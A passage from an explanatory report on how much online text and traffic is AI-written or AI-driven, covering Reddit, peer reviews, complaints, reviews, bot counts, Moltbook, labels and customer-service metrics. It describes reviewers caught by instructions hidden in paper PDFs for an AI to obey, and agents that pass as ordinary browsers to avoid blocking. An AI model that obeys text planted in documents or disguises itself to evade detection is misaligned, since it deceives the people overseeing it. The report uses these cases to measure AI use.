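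The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is the least trustworthy. The detector was already flagging at least 50 comments there in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues read some of these and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. A simpler explanation is that teenagers were posting repetitive jokes and spam, which is easy for a language model to predict. Detectors may raise false alarms elsewhere on Reddit too. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector built for GPT-2, a much older model, flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. Some of those posts may have come from AI, but false alarms at that rate would be several times the 0.4% worked out above.

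In La Cava and colleagues' data, information-seeking subreddits supplied 18% of the long comments and 30% of those flagged as AI-written. Social-support subreddits supplied 50% of the long comments but only 27% of the flagged ones, so their rate was about half the average. These counts support the paper's claim that AI text is more common in subreddits about technical knowledge, but not its claim that the same is true of those offering social support. The detector found hardly any AI text in r/SuicideWatch or r/mentalhealth. Its results suggest that, at least until the end of 2024, nearly all long replies to people in distress on these forums came from other people.

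Readers did not seem to mind the AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on flagged and unflagged comments in 102 subreddit-months. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the AI comments did better in 25 of those. However, they matched comments only by subreddit and month, so topic or length may explain some of the difference.

More recent evidence measures change in the prevalence of AI-written text, but not its overall level. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* uses 223,775 comments from 149 communities to test whether AI-like answers increased more in information-seeking communities than in comparison communities. By one detector, they fell by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. By another, the relative change was close to zero (−0.5%, with an interval from −3.0% to 2.2%). This is evidence against a disproportionate rise in AI answers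 to factual questions. But the comparison would show no difference if AI comments had doubled everywhere on Reddit.

### Peer reviews

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers and give formal feedback, and AI use is far more common there than on Reddit. Using the mixture model described earlier, Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several computer science conferences in 2023 and 2024.

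Two years later the share was much higher. After a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis, Pangram, which makes several of the detectors mentioned so far, ran its EditLens detector on all of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. EditLens sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half.

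Pangram sells this detector, so its own error check deserves scrutiny. The company ran EditLens on ICLR 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. EditLens wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. At those rates, 76,000 human-written reviews would produce about 100 false alarms, but EditLens flagged more than 38,000. False alarms of this kind therefore explain almost none of the result, unless reviewers' own style has changed a great deal since 2022.

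The check is less informative about the 21%. That figure depends on distinguishing reviews written by AI from those written by a person and polished by AI, and the 2022 reviews contain no polished text to test this on. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saha and colleagues ran five other detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often classed polished human reviews as AI-written. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a reviewer's own opinions in an AI's words. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a commentary on the data, notes that some clearly AI-written reviews also seem to have gone unflagged. The finding that over half the reviews involved AI is more reliable than the 21% figure.

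Kim and colleagues' own study is the most useful evidence on peer review, because it compares several measures at one conference. ICML 2026, which had 17,886 reviewers, ran two rules side by side. One banned AI at every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Under the ban, three ways of measuring AI use gave very different answers:

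| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | Reviews containing phrases planted for an AI to repeat | 1.5% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% |
| Pangram, on a sample | Reviews not classed as human-written | 47.8% |

For the first measure, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF for any AI reading it to include two specific phrases in its output. They drew the phrases at random from about 170,000, and estimated the chance of any false alarm among about 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. The 1.5% is therefore almost certainly a valid minimum. But the method missed reviewers who pasted in only part of the paper, deleted the phrases, or gave the AI only a draft review to improve.

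The survey figure is probably also too low, because people tend to under-report breaking rules. Fewer than one in ten of those eligible replied, and the organisers left out reviewers they had already caught. Pangram's figure could be too high or too low. The ban made an exception for ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now use language models, so a reviewer could follow the rule and still produce text that looks AI-edited. The survey counts reviewers, while the other two methods count reviews.

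Under the more lenient rule, the order of the last two measures reverses. 91.5% of reviewers reported using AI, while Pangram classed 63% of the reviews of papers under that rule as AI-generated or mixed. Among reviewers who used AI, two-thirds had used it to understand the paper, which leaves no mark on the text that even a perfect detector could find.

The conference also ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned a rule to some of the reviewers who were willing to work under either one. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group under the ban and 35.4% in the other group. Because assignment was random, the 13-percentage-point gap must come almost entirely from the rule. The detector was therefore responding to real differences in AI use, and not only to quirks of reviewers' style, though this does not show that either percentage is accurate.

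The harm to authors depends on whether AI supplied a review's wording or its judgment. The lenient rule prohibited uses such as asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for questions to put to its authors, and 36.5% of the reviewers under it admitted to at least one prohibited use. Emi infers from the ICLR data that AI is doing much of the judging, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. The ICML experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Papers that the organisers randomly moved to the ban received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, against 3.32 for those left under the lenient rule, even though AI use differed between the groups. The higher scores at ICLR may partly reflect a tendency of reviewers who use AI to score papers higher anyway. But both ICML rules prohibited fully AI-written reviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about the scores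 those would give.

### Complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting agencies and forwards them to the companies to answer. From 2015 it published the text of complaints if the writers agreed. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture model to 687,241 complaints filed from January 2022 onwards. The estimated AI share of the text was 1.5% before ChatGPT, when it should have been zero. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023, then more slowly to 17.7% by August 2024.

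When Liang and colleagues tested the method on old complaints mixed with AI text, it slightly overestimated the AI share. True shares of 15.0% and 17.5% gave estimates of 17.1% and 19.4%, so an estimate of 17.7% corresponds to a true share of about 15.7%. But the method probably misses more AI text than this error adds, because it could not reliably detect AI text that people had revised heavily. Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound. The slow growth after mid-2023 may mean that most people inclined to use AI were already doing so, or that text from newer models was harder to recognise.

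Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) got a lower figure from the same database in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*. They ran a detection program on 1.13 million complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 and counted only those with an AI score of at least 99%. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met that threshold. The two results are compatible because Shin and colleagues counted whole complaints that were almost certainly AI-written, while Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences.

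Neither estimate describes complaints today, because the complaints have changed. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that their number roughly doubled each year, from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. In a separate statement, the CFPB blamed several overlapping causes, including credit-repair firms that misuse the process, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent. It did not say how much each contributed.

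Many of the new complaints are copies. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3.8 million published texts, using an AI model for the analysis. Three in five of those from 2025 matched another complaint word for word, and 204 letters accounted for a quarter of all the texts the bureau had ever published. In 2015, 3.2% were copies, according to *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on McKenna's blog, FrankonFraud. The same post reports over 724,000 copies in 2025, which implies that about 1.2 million texts were published that year, covering fewer than a fifth of the 6.6 million complaints.

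When people copy letters, the share of texts written by AI can differ from the share of people using AI. If a chatbot drafts one letter and 50,000 people send it, a detector counts 50,000 AI-written complaints, although AI wrote only one. A popular template written by a human lawyer would lower the AI share in the same way. Copying may also help explain the large differences between states in 2024, when Liang and colleagues' estimates ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas. A few widely shared letters could change a small state's figure a lot, though so could a small sample. Estimates made after removing duplicates would measure how much of the writing AI does, while those that include duplicates measure how much of a company's incoming mail AI wrote.

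Outside researchers can no longer extend the series with new complaints, because the CFPB stopped publishing complaint texts in August 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives*, 2026). The bureau argued that unverified, one-sided accounts had little use and often misled people. It says the older texts remain available in an online reading room. Those texts could still support an estimate for 2025 and the first half of 2026.

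For other public bodies, the evidence consists mostly of what officials have noticed. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) gathered 84 cases from 11 countries in which government officials (58 cases) or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests to AI. The requests include complaints, court claims, benefit applications and responses to public consultations. Schmitz and colleagues say their data cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and only some of the surges they chart began around ChatGPT's release. In almost every case, people seem to have had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves. There is little sign so far of agents filing requests on their own.

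Individual officials sometimes give much higher figures. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party estimated that AI had played some part in half of the emails it received, according to *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of that newspaper's report. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) describes a Welsh council's annual report, which notes a rise in the likely use of AI for complaints about social services. Staff who read such letters every day may recognise AI text quite well, but they cannot discover the cases they miss. A long letter full of legal citations also takes them longer to handle than three short ones, which could make AI letters seem more numerous than they are.

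### Customer reviews

Reviews of products and businesses are harder to study with detectors because many are short, and those with the most reason to generate them in bulk, such as firms faking praise for themselves or attacks on rivals, also have reason to disguise them. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, therefore used only the date, star rating, company and verification status of each review, without trying to classify the text. Their data covered 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses.

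Their method relies on two comparisons. The first is between the days just before and just after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, which happened on ten dates in those two years. The second is between verified reviews, which Trustpilot has tied to a confirmed transaction or experience, and unverified ones, which are easier to fake. The estimated effect is

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

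Suppose the share of one-star ratings rises from 20.0% to 21.0% among unverified reviews in the week after a new model is released, and from 10.0% to 10.2% among verified ones. Whatever affected both groups, such as a holiday or a postal strike, should account for 0.2 points of the rise among unverified reviews. The other 0.8 points would be the effect of the new model.

Lerman and colleagues found that unverified ratings fell relative to verified ones in the seven days after these events, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. The effect was small, and strongest for the companies with the most and the fewest reviews. They also found short bursts of reviewing after new models came out. New models, not price cuts, drove the change in ratings. The price cuts' lack of effect is not surprising, since reviews already cost very little to generate. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, the text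 of a thousand 150-token reviews would have cost about 30 cents.

The study is good evidence that AI changed reviewing on Trustpilot, because it is hard to explain otherwise why unverified ratings in particular shifted just after OpenAI's announcements. The cause of the shift is less certain. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors, but acknowledge that firms may also have been posting AI-written praise that Trustpilot's filters caught more often. Another possibility is that a better chatbot made it easier for angry customers with real grievances to write reviews, some of which would have been unverified. The study did not analyze the text of the reviews, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

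The method also cannot show how many reviews AI writes, because it measures only a change. A rise in AI's share of unverified reviews from 5% before a release to 6% after it could have exactly the same effect on ratings as a rise from 40% to 41%. The method does not count people who used AI steadily throughout, or verified customers who used it to tidy their prose. The data also exclude reviews that Trustpilot had already removed. For these reasons, Lerman and colleagues say they cannot estimate the total.

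Trustpilot's removal figures do not measure how many reviews are written with AI. The company reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, a rate that has changed little from year to year, and says its automated systems find about 82% of those. But a person paid by a restaurant can write fake praise by hand, and a real diner can ask a chatbot to describe a real meal. The steady removal rate could mean either that AI has not made fake reviews more common or that the filters now miss more of them.

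### Why the highest shares are in long texts that people write as a chore

The estimates are highest for peer reviews and complaints, where people have to produce long texts that few would write for pleasure. One explanation, from Schmitz and colleagues, is that dealing with an institution takes effort, and AI reduces that effort most when the task involves formal writing or complicated rules. Peer reviewers are in a similar position. Submissions to ICML almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, many reviewers had to serve because they had submitted papers themselves, and those who broke the rules on AI use often cited their workload.

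People also have more reason to use AI when good wording is rewarded. Shin and colleagues found that companies gave relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of probably AI-written complaints and 39.9% of probably human-written ones. Because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not, the team also ran experiments in which participants acted as complaint handlers and read versions of complaints with the same facts. Participants were more likely to grant relief when an AI had improved the presentation. On Reddit, by contrast, much of the point of commenting is to say something oneself.

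The link with length is partly an effect of the methods, because detectors need long texts. But length alone cannot explain the differences. The Reddit comments that La Cava and colleagues kept after filtering were at least about 190 words long, and well under 1% of them were classified as AI-written at a 99% threshold. Shin and colleagues used the same threshold with a different detector and classified 9.8% of complaints from early 2024 as AI-written.

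ICLR 2026 offers a closer comparison, because the same community of researchers wrote both the papers and the reviews, and Pangram analysed both. AI had a part in over half of the reviews and apparently wrote 21% of all reviews outright, while 61% of the papers were mostly human-written and only 9% were more than half AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if length mattered most, because papers are much longer than reviews. The comparison is rough, because Pangram used one detector for the papers and another for the reviews, but it fits the idea that researchers hand over more of the writing when the work is someone else's.

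Short replies could be an exception. Accepting a suggested "thanks, that works for me" takes less effort than asking a chatbot for a complaint letter, and people send far more such replies than complaints. No detector could count accepted suggestions, so any estimate would have to come from the companies whose software offers them.

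## Counts of bots, agents and labelled AI messages

Some evidence concerns only who or what sent a message, so it can cover replies too short for text detectors. Network firms classify the requests that reach websites, social platforms estimate how many of their accounts are fake, and several new laws require AI systems to identify themselves. The best-known figure of this kind is that bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages on one large network in June 2026. Because it measures automated page requests, it is a poor guide to how much of people's contact with each other involves AI.

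### How a network firm recognises a bot

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. More than 20% of the web uses this network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the company's blog. Many of its customers want to control bots, which are programs that contact websites automatically, so Cloudflare estimates whether each request for a page or file came from a person or a program.

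Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly a program) to 99 (almost certainly a person). One engine compares every request with a database of known malicious patterns and gives confident matches a score of 1. A machine-learning model produces most of the other scores. It uses technical details the browser sends and the visitor's behaviour during the session to predict the probability that the visitor is human. An optional script, invisible to the visitor, looks for browsers that software is running without a visible window. For the public statistics on its Radar dashboard, Cloudflare counts scores of 1 to 29 as bots and higher scores as people, according to its *Bot classes*.

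If the scores were literal percentages, this cut-off would count a visitor with a 35% chance of being human as human, so it probably misses many borderline bots. *Bot scores* gives no sensitivity or specificity, which outsiders would need to correct the total for errors. Cloudflare also retrains the model often and warns customers that scores can shift when it does, so part of any rise in the bot share could come from better detection.

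Bot counts err in both directions. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) notes that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet appear in a website's logs as ordinary Chrome visits. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

### What passed half, and how little of it was agents

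On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online for the first time. The announcement was based on bots' 57.5% share of requests for HTML, the files that hold a page's text and structure. flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* pointed out that about two-thirds of traffic was human when the same dashboard was set to show all traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same data, puts bots at about 35% of all web requests.

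Both shares can be correct, because a person's browser requests images, fonts and scripts along with each page, while a crawler (a bot that copies pages in bulk) may take only the text. The figures are consistent if people's browsers make about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do. The blog accuses Prince of picking the higher number to promote a product that charges AI companies for crawling. Prince's claim holds for web pages but not for internet traffic in general. Even for web pages, this may not have been the first time bots overtook people. According to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*, Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that bots unconnected with AI were already ahead of people at the start of that year.

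Other firms report different totals because each sees only its own customers' traffic. Thales, a security company, put the automated share at 53% for 2025 (Help Net Security, *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*). Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, put it at 42% for 2024 (TechSpot, *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, 2026). TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites, compared only AI bots with people and found one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, or about 3% of the two combined (Digiday).

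AI agents make up a small but fast-growing share of AI-driven traffic. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reported that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level, but it was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Crawlers gathering training data made up 74%, and scrapers, which fetch current information, such as prices, for AI products, made up the other 24%.

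In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a HUMAN executive gave a different figure, saying that agents accounted for about 2% of all the traffic the company observed. The two figures cannot be for the same month, since 1.7% of one part of the traffic must be less than 1.7% of the whole. More recently, DataDome, which also sells bot protection, reported that agent traffic rose 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would multiply agent traffic by about 4.4, far less than a factor of 80.

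### Why a request is not an interaction

A parent shopping for a pushchair might open six product pages, which a network firm would record as six human requests. If the parent instead asks a research agent one question, the agent might open 20 pages, and the bots' share of these page requests rises from 0% to 100%. Neither search involves talking to another person. Sandi Besen, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, gave the figure of 20 as a reason not to read the bot share as a fall in human activity.

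One question to ChatGPT can also produce several page requests, which complicates the growth figures. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that requests from ChatGPT-User, the bot that visits pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, peaked at 16 times their level at the start of the year. The request counts don't show how much of that increase came from people asking more questions and how much from ChatGPT opening more pages per question.

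Training crawlers don't interact with people. In June 2026, they made 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Weiss and colleagues. Even agents mostly do things that people used to do alone. HUMAN Security found 77% of agents' activity on product and search pages, 9% on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2% at checkout. Some of that may replace asking a shop assistant, but most of it probably replaces browsing.

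The bot share also leaves out nearly all the AI-mediated interaction defined earlier. Network firms count someone who confides in a chatbot for two hours as a person using a website. An AI-assisted email is sent from a person's own account, and Cloudflare's page-request figure excludes email anyway. The bot share could therefore rise without people talking to each other any less, or stay level while chatbots replace many of their conversations.

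### Fake accounts and hybrid accounts

Accounts are closer to what we want to measure, because they post, reply and send messages to people. The fullest public argument about how many are fake took place in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter, now X. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show ads to. Its staff reviewed random samples of thousands of accounts by hand, using private data such as phone numbers and IP addresses. Cyabra and CounterAction, two firms that Musk hired, estimated 11% and 5.3% respectively. The audience-research companies SparkToro and Followerwonk estimated 19.4%. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) had earlier estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

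Differences in the denominator explain some of this. Before drawing its sample, Twitter removed the spam accounts it already knew about, so its figure covers only those its filters had missed. SparkToro and Followerwonk looked at accounts that had posted in the previous 90 days, which leaves out people who only read. If a fifth of the accounts that post are spam, but only a quarter of daily users post, spam accounts could be 5% of daily users. The studies also counted different things. Varol and colleagues looked for automated accounts, including bots that deceive no one, such as those that post weather reports, whereas Twitter looked for deceptive accounts, including ten false profiles run by one person by hand.

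The number of fake accounts a platform reports depends heavily on when it counts them. Meta estimated that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users in early 2025 were fake, but it had also removed about a billion fake accounts that quarter, many before anyone could have encountered them. Only the platforms can now make such estimates well. X ended most of the outside research when it ended free access to its data in 2023.

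Bots' share of accounts can also differ greatly from their share of messages. In *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), the Pew Research Center estimated that automated accounts posted about two-thirds of the tweeted links to popular websites, although other estimates at the time found that only a small minority of users were bots.

Hybrid accounts, which a person and an AI agent share, do not fit these categories. If someone writes 30 messages in a week and an agent writes another 70 from the same account, the platform would not count the account as fake, because its owner is real and uses their own name, even though 70% of its messages are AI-delegated. Software that scores whole accounts would have to label all 100 messages human or all 100 automated. A platform could count the 70 if the agent posted through an official connection for software, but not if it used the ordinary app as its owner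 does. As personal agents spread, fake-account estimates will miss more of the AI-written messages that people receive.

### Moltbook and the reverse error

Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, and Meta bought it in March. People there were mistaken for AIs, the reverse of the usual mistake on most social networks. Posts about machine consciousness and a new religion attracted worldwide attention as evidence of how agents behave among themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and describes a society without human users.

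Moltbook's membership figures were unreliable from the start. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. A simple script could register any number of agents. People could also post as "agents" themselves, because the site had no way to check that an AI was involved.

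Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the times of their posts. The software behind most agents wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured how much the intervals varied using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while an owner who keeps stepping in might produce gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 9 hours, which give 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

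These percentages exclude more than four-fifths of the 55,932 agents in the data, which had posted too rarely to classify. The test is also uncertain. Li checked it mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the restart, as expected if their owners were actively involved. But owners who watched the site closely would have reconnected first even if they never told their agents what to post. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional content and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, were not significantly associated with timing.

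An agent's autonomy is also a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent can follow its schedule and still argue a case that its owner wrote. The MIT Technology Review article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) calls the result closer to puppetry than autonomy.

A much smaller study became better known. Copeland's *Could AI be making social media feel more human than it is?* opens by claiming that 6% human content is enough to generate 42% of the engagement on a platform built for AI. The figures come from GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, for which the company ran its own AI-detection software on posts from a single crawl. The software classed 117 posts as AI-written, 7 as mixed and 8 as human, which leaves 2 unaccounted for. The 8 posts classed as human had attracted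 about 42% of all the comments.

Eight posts are too few to support a general rule about engagement. The median was 18 comments for the human posts and 6 for the AI posts. If every post had received its group's median, the human posts would have drawn about 17% of the comments, so most of the 42% they did draw must come from one or a few very busy threads. GPTZero acknowledges that such threads can distort the result. It is also uncertain whether people wrote the eight posts. If AI had written all 134 posts, a detector that missed 6% of AI texts would still have labelled about eight as human. GPTZero's one example of a human post is in Japanese, and some detectors miss more AI text in languages other than English.

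GPTZero's 6% and Li's 55% can both be correct, because a person can tell an agent what to post and let it choose the words. Four accounts, apparently working together, produced 32% of all the comments in Li's data.

### Labels required by law

If every AI system identified itself, nobody would need to infer AI use from timing or style. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

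These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but generators already on the market got until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. The European Commission had proposed giving them until February 2, 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on the earlier date.

A firm that tells customers they are talking to an AI could easily count those conversations. But Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it to publish the total or send it to a regulator, so the data stay with the firm. The article also doesn't require someone who sends a friend an AI-drafted apology to say so, and its marking rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. Labels would therefore miss many AI-assisted messages even if every company complied.

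Non-compliance lowers the count further, because the labelled share is the true share multiplied by the rate of compliance. If AI handles 30% of a country's customer chats and 60% of those carry the required notice, the labelled share is 18%. If compliance rises to 90% the next year and AI use stays the same, the labelled share rises to 27%, and AI use seems to have grown by half. Those most likely to ignore the rule, such as fraudsters posing as friends or lonely strangers, also run some of the conversations that researchers most want to count.

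American states have narrower rules. Since 2019, California has prohibited bots from misleading people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's 2024 law requires many businesses to disclose an AI only when a customer asks, so a count of disclosures there would partly measure how suspicious customers are. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is unusual in requiring operators to report a count. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be useful for studying risk, but without the number of conversations they cannot show how much people talk to companion chatbots.

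### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds to its model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to pick green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, about half the words in human text should be green.

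Suppose a watermarked model chooses green words 70% of the time. A 200-word email would then contain about 140 green words, a number a person would reach by chance in fewer than one in ten million emails. A ten-word text message would contain about 7, which a person would reach 17% of the time. Watermarks are therefore unreliable on short messages, as ordinary detectors are, but their false alarm rate is known in advance and does not change as people pick up AI phrasing. For a large collection, the average share of green words could still give a good estimate of how much of the text is watermarked, much as word frequencies do for AI text.

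Making that estimate would require both the key, which the AI company holds, and the messages, which a different company usually holds. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices could run the check. Each key also detects text from only one company's models. Paraphrasing can remove the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave it out. Companies may also have commercial reasons to leave it out. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark but had not released it, partly because a survey suggested that many users would switch to a rival that didn't use one. For all these reasons, a count of watermarked text would underestimate the amount of AI-written text.

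### Proof that a person is behind an account

Proof of personhood certifies people instead of marking machines. An issuer checks a passport, a face or, as the company World does, an iris, and gives each person one credential to use online. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which neither the issuer nor the websites can trace how the holder uses the credential. A platform could then count the accounts that have a distinct person behind them, which would have immediately revealed Moltbook's 88-to-1 ratio of accounts to people.

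However, the credential proves only that a person exists, not that the person wrote a given message. Owners can lend or sell their credentials, or let an agent write from a verified account, so a researcher who treats verified accounts as human will miss that AI use. A researcher who treats unverified accounts as AI will overcount it, since many people will not want to scan their eyes to join a forum. The privacy protections also prevent researchers from following one person across sites, so they cannot work out what share of anyone's contacts is human.

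Belson describes "signed agents", which act for an individual user and attach a cryptographic signature to their requests so that Cloudflare can verify where they come from. Cloudflare could count these far more reliably than agents it has to recognise by their behaviour. But an operator gains from signing only if websites admit signed agents and turn away unsigned ones. If a site blocks every agent it recognises, the operator does better by making its agent look like an ordinary Chrome user, and the agent is then counted as a person.

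## Customer service: company records, staffing and surveys

Companies log almost every call, chat and email from their customers, so customer service should be the easiest field in which to measure AI's share. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, told CX Dive (2025) that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer inquiries. Salesforce, which sells business software, reports that AI has resolved more than 63% of over five million conversations on its help site. But outsiders cannot check these figures against the logs, and companies define "handled" and "resolved" differently. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, complains that definitions of a resolution vary "wildly" across the market.

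### One log, several AI shares

The broadest measure counts every contact that AI touched, even if an employee did most of the work. A narrower measure counts contacts that AI kept from reaching human staff, whether or not the customer got any help. The resolution rate is the share of contacts that a company counts as settled by AI without a human employee. Companies can also count contacts in which AI only advised an employee, for example by suggesting a reply. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes suggestions, which propose an action to a person, from autonomous resolutions, in which AI carries out the action and closes the issue.

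An invented log of 100 contacts shows how far these measures can diverge:

| What happened | Contacts |
|---|---|
| An employee handled the contact without AI | 10 |
| An employee handled it using replies that AI suggested | 10 |
| AI answered first, then an employee took over | 20 |
| AI asked a question and the customer left | 5 |
| AI answered and the customer gave up, still with the problem | 10 |
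| AI answered and the customer left without comment, with the problem solved | 15 |
| AI answered and the customer confirmed that it had helped | 30 |

The company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI touched the contact | 100 − 10 | 90% |
| AI dealt with the customer directly | 20 + 5 + 10 + 15 + 30 | 80% |
| AI "resolved" the contact, out of those it dealt with directly | 55 ÷ 80 | 69% |
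| The contact never reached an employee | 5 + 10 + 15 + 30 | 60% |
| AI "resolved" the contact, out of all contacts | 10 + 15 + 30 | 55% |
| AI solved the problem | 15 + 30 | 45% |
| The customer confirmed that AI had solved it | 30 | 30% |
| AI only advised an employee | 10 | 10% |

The best figure depends on the question. AI wrote or conducted part of the exchange in 90 of the contacts, so 90% is the share of AI-mediated interaction as defined earlier. The 60% figure is more relevant to the worry about lost contact between people, because the 20 customers whom AI passed on did speak to an employee. Companies most often publish a resolution rate, which measures neither AI mediation nor lost human contact.

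### How a customer who gives up becomes a resolution

Intercom sells a support agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" when the customer replies with approval, such as "Ok thanks", and "assumed" when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A conversation therefore counts as resolved if a frustrated customer closes the window, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to an employee.

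Some companies set Fin to collect more information before it transfers a customer to an employee. If a customer asks for an employee and then doesn't answer Fin's request for details, Fin still records a resolution. But if a customer leaves after Fin has only asked a clarifying question, Intercom records the conversation as abandoned, so the 55 resolutions in the invented log exclude five such customers.

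Intercom also cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a post on the company's user forum, points out that Intercom cannot do this if the customer phones instead. If six of the ten customers who gave up in the invented log phone the next day and speak to an employee, the log gains six new contacts but still has 55 resolutions, even though the number of customers who needed an employee has risen from 40 to 46.

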